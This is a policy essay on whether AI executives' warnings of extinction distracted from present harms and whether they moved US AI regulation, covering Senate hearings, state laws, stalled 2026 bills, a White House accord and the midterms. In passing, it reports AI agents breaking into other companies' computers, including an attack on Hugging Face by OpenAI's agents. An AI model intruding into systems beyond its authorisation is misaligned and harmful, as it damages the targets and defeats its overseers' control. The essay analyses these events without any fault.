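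*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish opinion articles, found that articles about short-term risks increased more after ChatGPT's release than articles about long-term risks. Most of the articles did not argue about risk, and only 11 focused on long-term risk, so the sample is small. Sweden may also be unusual, since *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage of every type of AI risk except privacy and security varied between countries.

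Better counts would still leave a problem, because the share of articles on present harms can fall while their number rises. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in one year, 40 of them on present harms. The next year it publishes 300, with 100 on present harms and 30 on extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 40 to 33 per cent, but readers have 60 more articles about them. To show that extinction took attention away from present harms, a critic would need to know what the newspaper would have printed instead of those 30 articles. It might have printed more about discrimination, or something unrelated to AI.

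### What lawmakers discuss

Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the idea that talk of catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms, but it does not settle how such talk affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. In discussing the result, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, notes that lawmakers could neglect present harms even if voters did not.

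The best-studied hearings are the six on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, beginning with Altman's. Leach (2026) analysed all 15 hours of testimony in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Leach, a strong critic of the industry, concluded that the hearings pushed present harms aside. She attributed this to three ideas that companies promoted and senators took up, not to warnings of catastrophe. The ideas were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that light regulation is the American way and strict regulation the Chinese one.

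Optimism came from outside the industry too. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, told the senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach noticed that senators tended to leave out the witnesses' caveats. For example, Altman had said his company's systems could not yet help cure cancer or solve climate change, but Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

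If Leach is right, present harms lost attention mainly to promises, which every AI company makes, including those whose leaders dismiss extinction. But she looked for the shared assumptions behind the testimony and did not count how much time each subject received, so her work cannot show that extinction took up little of it. The hearing schedule gives some indication of how the time was divided. After two hearings at which Altman and Amodei testified about the dangers of advanced AI, the subcommittee devoted one hearing to journalism and another to election deepfakes.

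In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. The documents dealt most often with security weaknesses, unreliable systems and failures of governance. Environmental damage and the devaluation of human work received little attention. The MIT AI Risk Repository found that privacy and a lack of transparency were among the five most common subjects in a wider collection of about 1,000 documents, most of them also US federal.

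This partly supports the critics, since energy use was one of Calo's examples of a neglected problem. But the top subjects on the list are mostly faults in systems that people already use, so it would be hard to argue that extinction had displaced environmental damage. Both counts draw on the same archive and rely on an AI model to classify the documents. The archive mostly leaves out general laws, such as those against discrimination, that apply to AI without mentioning it. Because Hung and colleagues treat the six years as one period, their figures cannot show what changed in 2023.

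State legislatures have concentrated on present harms. Of the 144 AI laws that states enacted in 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing* cites a University of Florida analysis showing that the largest group of bills that year, about a fifth, concerned governments' own use of AI. In 2026, legislators in at least six more states introduced bills on catastrophic risk, which IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* lists. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* found that chatbots and children became a main focus of state lawmaking the same year. Interest in both kinds of danger grew together, which is the opposite of what we would expect if talk of catastrophe drew attention away from present harms.

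International summits are a better example for the critics. Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had four round tables on risk. Three covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered subjects ranging from elections to fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms, which was true but also convenient for a government that wanted to attract AI companies. The emphasis had changed by the next full summit, held in Paris in February 2025, whose themes included the future of work and AI in the public interest.

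A British House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out catastrophe, and it noted that there were no reliable early warning signs.

### Official language before and after 2023

Kayser-Bril gives the most specific evidence that executives changed what governments talk about, by contrasting two official lists of AI risks, one American (2016) and one European (2021), with von der Leyen's speech of September 2023.

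The American half of the comparison is weak. The Obama White House's main report on AI from 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the fear that superintelligent machines could escape human control and cause human extinction. It noted that prominent people in the industry had recently voiced this fear, and concluded that it should have little effect on current policy. Kayser-Bril may have had another document in mind, or meant only that extinction was missing from a formal list of risks. Either way, American officials had heard the warning seven years before the statement.

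The European half is stronger, because Commission president Ursula von der Leyen did adopt the signatories' words. But he compares a policy document with a speech, and speeches tend to be more dramatic. In the same speech, von der Leyen also urged the European Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. The final Act kept its rules on present harms and added duties for the most capable models. If the extinction statement had displaced concern about present harms in Brussels, the negotiators would probably have dropped some of the old rules.

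The same thing happened in Washington a month later, when President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers' rights. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and critic of exaggerated claims about AI, has since said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He cited the order as a case in which campaigners on safety and on present harms had helped each other.

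Officials began to talk about catastrophe in 2023, and the executives' statement was probably one reason. There is little sign that they stopped talking about any other subject as a result.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Hoes and Gilardi varied the topic of the headlines, and Trippenbach and colleagues varied the theme of the message. Neither group tested whether the same warning has a different effect when it comes from the head of an AI company. Published experiments on that question are hard to find. This is a serious gap, because the deflection charge is about warnings from people with a commercial interest in AI.

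Surveys suggest that many listeners would be suspicious. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 42 per cent thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 per cent thought they did.

A distrusted speaker can still be persuasive when he seems to be arguing against his own interests. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal was more persuasive when he argued for tougher courts than when he argued for more lenient ones. An executive who says that his product could kill everyone may benefit in the same way, unless listeners have already heard that such warnings are good for business.

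A researcher could test this by showing several groups the same warning, attributed to an AI executive, a university scientist or nobody. Half of each group would first read that critics consider such warnings a business tactic. Everyone would then divide a fixed budget between enforcing rules on present harms and preventing catastrophe, which would force a choice that rating each one separately does not. If the executive's warning shifted less money to preventing catastrophe than the scientist's did, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines would probably overstate what executives can achieve by speaking for themselves.

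## Have the warnings made regulation more likely?

The executives' warnings have probably helped put frontier-model legislation on the agenda in Washington, but Congress had not passed any by 2 December 2026. Nobody can say exactly how much the warnings contributed. Over the same years, AI became far more capable, AI agents broke into other companies' computers, and many voters turned against data centres. Any of these could have made legislators want new rules even without the warnings.

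### What followed the warnings of 2023

Governments acted three times in the six months after the statement on extinction. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Two days later Britain opened its summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and more than two dozen other signatories declared that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

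The executives' influence is clearest in the summit. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May 2023 and announced the summit two weeks later. The American measures had more causes. The White House had published principles against discrimination and surveillance by AI in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and it called in the heads of AI companies twelve days before Altman testified to the Senate. ChatGPT's success would probably have led to some government response even without the warnings.

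None of this created a lasting federal obligation. The commitments and the declaration had no legal force, and a president can cancel an earlier president's executive order without Congress. Trump revoked Biden's order, including its sections on discrimination and workers' rights, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Biden administration had urged Congress to legislate, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), and in 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. Little came of either. This result would have satisfied a company that wanted to avoid regulation, but it is weak evidence of what the executives wanted, because so many technology bills fail in Congress.

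### How the capture charge became a case against any rule

Gurley and Americans for Prosperity made the regulatory capture argument against licensing in 2023, and senior officials in the Trump administration later took it up. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules, because the rules might be for the company's benefit.

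The best-known example came that October, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay comparing himself to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI, Clark wrote, find a real creature that they do not fully understand. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Clark said he found the attack perplexing. A week later Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its main requirements.

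Amodei's reply answers the charge for SB 53. But it could not satisfy someone who treats a large company's request for a rule as proof of regulatory capture. No exemption for small firms would change that person's mind, and they would take every new warning from Anthropic as another reason to reject what it asks for.

People can fear regulatory capture without opposing all regulation. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that he doubted Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it". His solution was a president and cabinet willing to break this pattern.

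Trump rejected the warnings themselves. In September 2026 he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, disagreed with the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to take the lead. An executive who only wanted to avoid federal regulation had little reason to keep warning people by then, because the president was already promising not to impose it.

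### Congress in September 2026

The mood in Congress changed within two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. His accusations drew 142 million views on X, Axios reported. By the following afternoon, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for colleagues on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for a "kill switch", and Representative Don Beyer hoped "warnings like these" would persuade other members to act quickly. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses the race with China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails.

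All five spoke before Amodei published his essay on 12 September, so the essay cannot have prompted them. Sanders and Lieu had already taken the same positions. Coxon was a junior researcher, and people in Washington were already nervous about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei and other executives may have made Coxon easier to believe by saying similar things for years, but their warnings had not produced a reaction like this one.

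Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, seems to have responded more to the attack than to any warning. He opened an investigation into OpenAI over it and later that month called for compulsory testing of models before release. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal already had a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Hawley said the administration was doing some of this informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued.

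For a few days a law looked possible. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the next week. It would have required companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). But on 29 September Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat he was negotiating with, said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

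The companies that had given the warnings disagreed about this bill. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was its strongest supporter in the industry, while Anthropic, many Democrats and safety groups feared that it would let companies police themselves. A senator who wanted to follow the executives' advice would have had to choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

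Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, tried to pass a different bill on 29 September. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He wanted a role for independent judges, and federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

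### The argument from competition with China

Cruz also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Johnson had made the same argument two weeks earlier, when he said that with a moratorium on AI "we will lose our edge to China". The reasoning is that Congress can slow American laboratories but not Chinese ones, so if it does, China will still build the dangerous models, somewhat later, and the United States will have given up its lead without becoming safer.

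This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but it has much less force against most of the bills in Congress, which did not propose one. A company can report a security incident without giving China time to catch up. Warner's 45-day wait could use up a quarter of American companies' lead if they were six months ahead and did nothing during it. But a company could keep improving its model during the wait, and the government could test the model while the company ran its own tests.

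The argument also assumes that China would refuse limits of its own. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, a small step. Trump said he had not wanted to do even that, "because we're leading".

AI executives, including Altman, helped to spread this argument, and Amodei accepts part of it. According to Newsweek, he would be open to a pause on advanced AI if it could be verified and included China, but he thinks that is unlikely. Without such a pause, he wants to slow China down by controlling chip exports, improving laboratories' security and preventing Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones. He thinks this would give democracies enough of a lead that they could slow down too. Executives who warn about China as well as AI have given Congress a reason to hesitate over the regulation that their warnings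 about AI support.

### The White House accord

Vance said in September that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". TechRadar objected, in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, that no lab had yet said which model it would delay. OpenAI halted the release of a new model on 28 September, and Anthropic later postponed training its next model. But on 29 September Vance said he preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

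That day Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies each agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. They also said they would try to stop their AI from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

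No law requires any of the companies to do this. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The accord's text says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which doesn't commit anyone to a date or a bill. If a company announced an audit and never held one, misled investors might sue it, or the Federal Trade Commission might act against it for deceptive business practices. But a company could keep the promise with weak controls and an undemanding auditor.

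The accord also added little to what the companies were already doing. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of its steps. Illinois law already requires an annual audit. Unlike the Massachusetts proposal, the accord does not require outsiders to measure how dangerous a model is. Huang and Zuckerberg, who have dismissed predictions of catastrophe, signed the same text as Amodei, which suggests that it required very little. Amodei said the same day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

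Trump signed an executive order on 29 September. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry. The conservative columnist Ward Clark (2026) wrote in *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* that within a week Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead American work on AI.

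Judged by the accord, the warnings did less for the public in 2026 than in 2023. Biden followed the companies' voluntary commitments in 2023 with a binding order. By 2 December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new federal laws and no real enforcement.

### What the public wants

Most Americans want more regulation than Congress has enacted. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI down would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 per cent wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

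Together, the two Quinnipiac figures show that distrust of the executives has not turned people against regulation. If everyone answered both questions, at least 65 per cent both distrusted the leaders and wanted guardrails, since 91 and 74 add up to 65 more than 100. Many people therefore do not share the view that a rule is suspect because an AI company asks for it.

The polls do not show that the warnings caused this support. People may want guardrails because they worry about chatbots, electricity bills or their jobs. "Guardrails" is also such a mild word that someone who wants to ban superintelligence and someone who wants age checks on chatbots could both say yes. The question about slowing down is more specific, and the majority in favor is much smaller.

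### What the midterms changed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought this made strong AI legislation much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided most people's votes. If so, the most important change in the prospects for regulation since the spring had little to do with warnings about extinction.

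Where AI affected voting, the issue was mostly data centres. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) found that anger about data centres helped Democrats in important races. Voters passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict them. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Bans on that scale could slow AI development more than Warner's bill would have, but voters may have supported the restrictions because of noise and electricity prices.

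A new law would still need Republican votes. On the morning after the election, Hashim expected the Democrats to have as many as 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump also keeps his veto. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives would have to join all the Democrats.

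Some members are preparing for the new Congress in January. Beyer and another Democrat, George Whitesides, are starting a House caucus on AI safety with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican sponsor of Lieu's kill-switch bill. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, wants a committee of both chambers like the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Warner told the Associated Press in September that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". A caucus cannot pass legislation, but its members could have a bill ready if another incident makes a vote possible.

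### Did the warnings open a window?

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a law becomes possible when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal and the politics are favourable at the same time. He called this a policy window and observed that it usually closes quickly. In September 2026 both parties had members who recognised the problem, and several bills were available. But Trump opposed regulation, Johnson deferred to him, and the Senate negotiators disagreed. The window seemed to open on 10 September and had closed by the end of the month.

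Executives can help people recognise a problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also supplied proposals, but they could not change who controlled the government. On this account, the warnings made a law more likely but were not enough to produce one, and the new Congress will be a better test than the old one. Congress has also struggled to pass other laws, which explains part of its failure to regulate AI. A bipartisan bill on children's safety online, which has nothing to do with extinction, has stalled repeatedly. When asked about AI, the Republican senator Rick Scott listed other things Congress had failed to do, including passing a budget.

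### Do repeated warnings lose credit?

People may learn to ignore an executive who says for years that AI could kill everyone while building it as fast as he can. Axios noted that when companies warn of catastrophe and spend hundreds of billions of dollars on speeding up AI, critics see the warnings as either hypocrisy or marketing. Trump's "hoax" remark is the extreme form of this reaction.

But the public was still listening in September. Coxon's message was much like Amodei's earlier ones but attracted far more attention, perhaps because Coxon had quit his job and given up his shares, so nobody could say he was promoting Anthropic. The recent attack on Hugging Face also made the danger easier to imagine. People seem to distrust the executives more than they doubt the danger, which would explain why a poll can find both wide distrust of AI leaders and wide support for guardrails. If so,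 further essays from chief executives may do less for regulation than evidence from outside their companies.

### Do the warnings divide people who want regulation?

Campaigners against present harms and campaigners against extinction might have more influence if they worked together, and companies would benefit if talk of catastrophe kept them apart. The two sides quarreled in 2023, when Gebru and colleagues attacked the open letter. Fight for the Future is a good test of whether the quarrel continued, because it cares about present harms and despises the executives. It is a digital rights group that has campaigned against AI in surveillance and war.

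Two days after Amodei's September essay, Fight for the Future published *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). The organization's director, Evan Greer, said in it that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but she agreed with them that the technology was dangerous. She asked for strict rules that would hold companies accountable for harm already done and prevent future harm, and told legislators to listen to independent experts and affected communities instead of executives.

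Greer did not dismiss the danger as a distraction, as some critics did in 2023, which suggests that the warnings have not divided people like her from those who fear extinction. She is only one campaigner, but later that week consumer and children's groups joined organisations that work on extinction risk in asking Senate leaders for binding standards, independent evaluations and the freedom for states to go further.

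The remaining disagreement is more about remedies. Greer wants laws that do not undermine open-source models, while many people who fear catastrophe think powerful models are especially dangerous when anyone can download them.

### Do the warnings steer law towards frontier models only?

This account fits the federal proposals of September 2026 well. The bills from Warner, from Trahan and Obernolte, and from Lieu and Moran all deal mainly with frontier models, as does the White House accord. None would do much for a job applicant rejected by a biased program. Warner said he had made his bill "as pared down as possible". He left employment and liability for later because he thought Congress might miss those too if it did not get safety right.

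That list might suit an executive who wanted to keep rules away from hiring software. But Warner's choice also has an innocent explanation, which is that a short bill on one subject is easier to pass, though his did not pass either. Democrats also kept working on present harms. On one day in October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on catastrophic risk, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. State legislatures still concentrate on present harms. So far the warnings have influenced the subject of federal bills more than the law itself.
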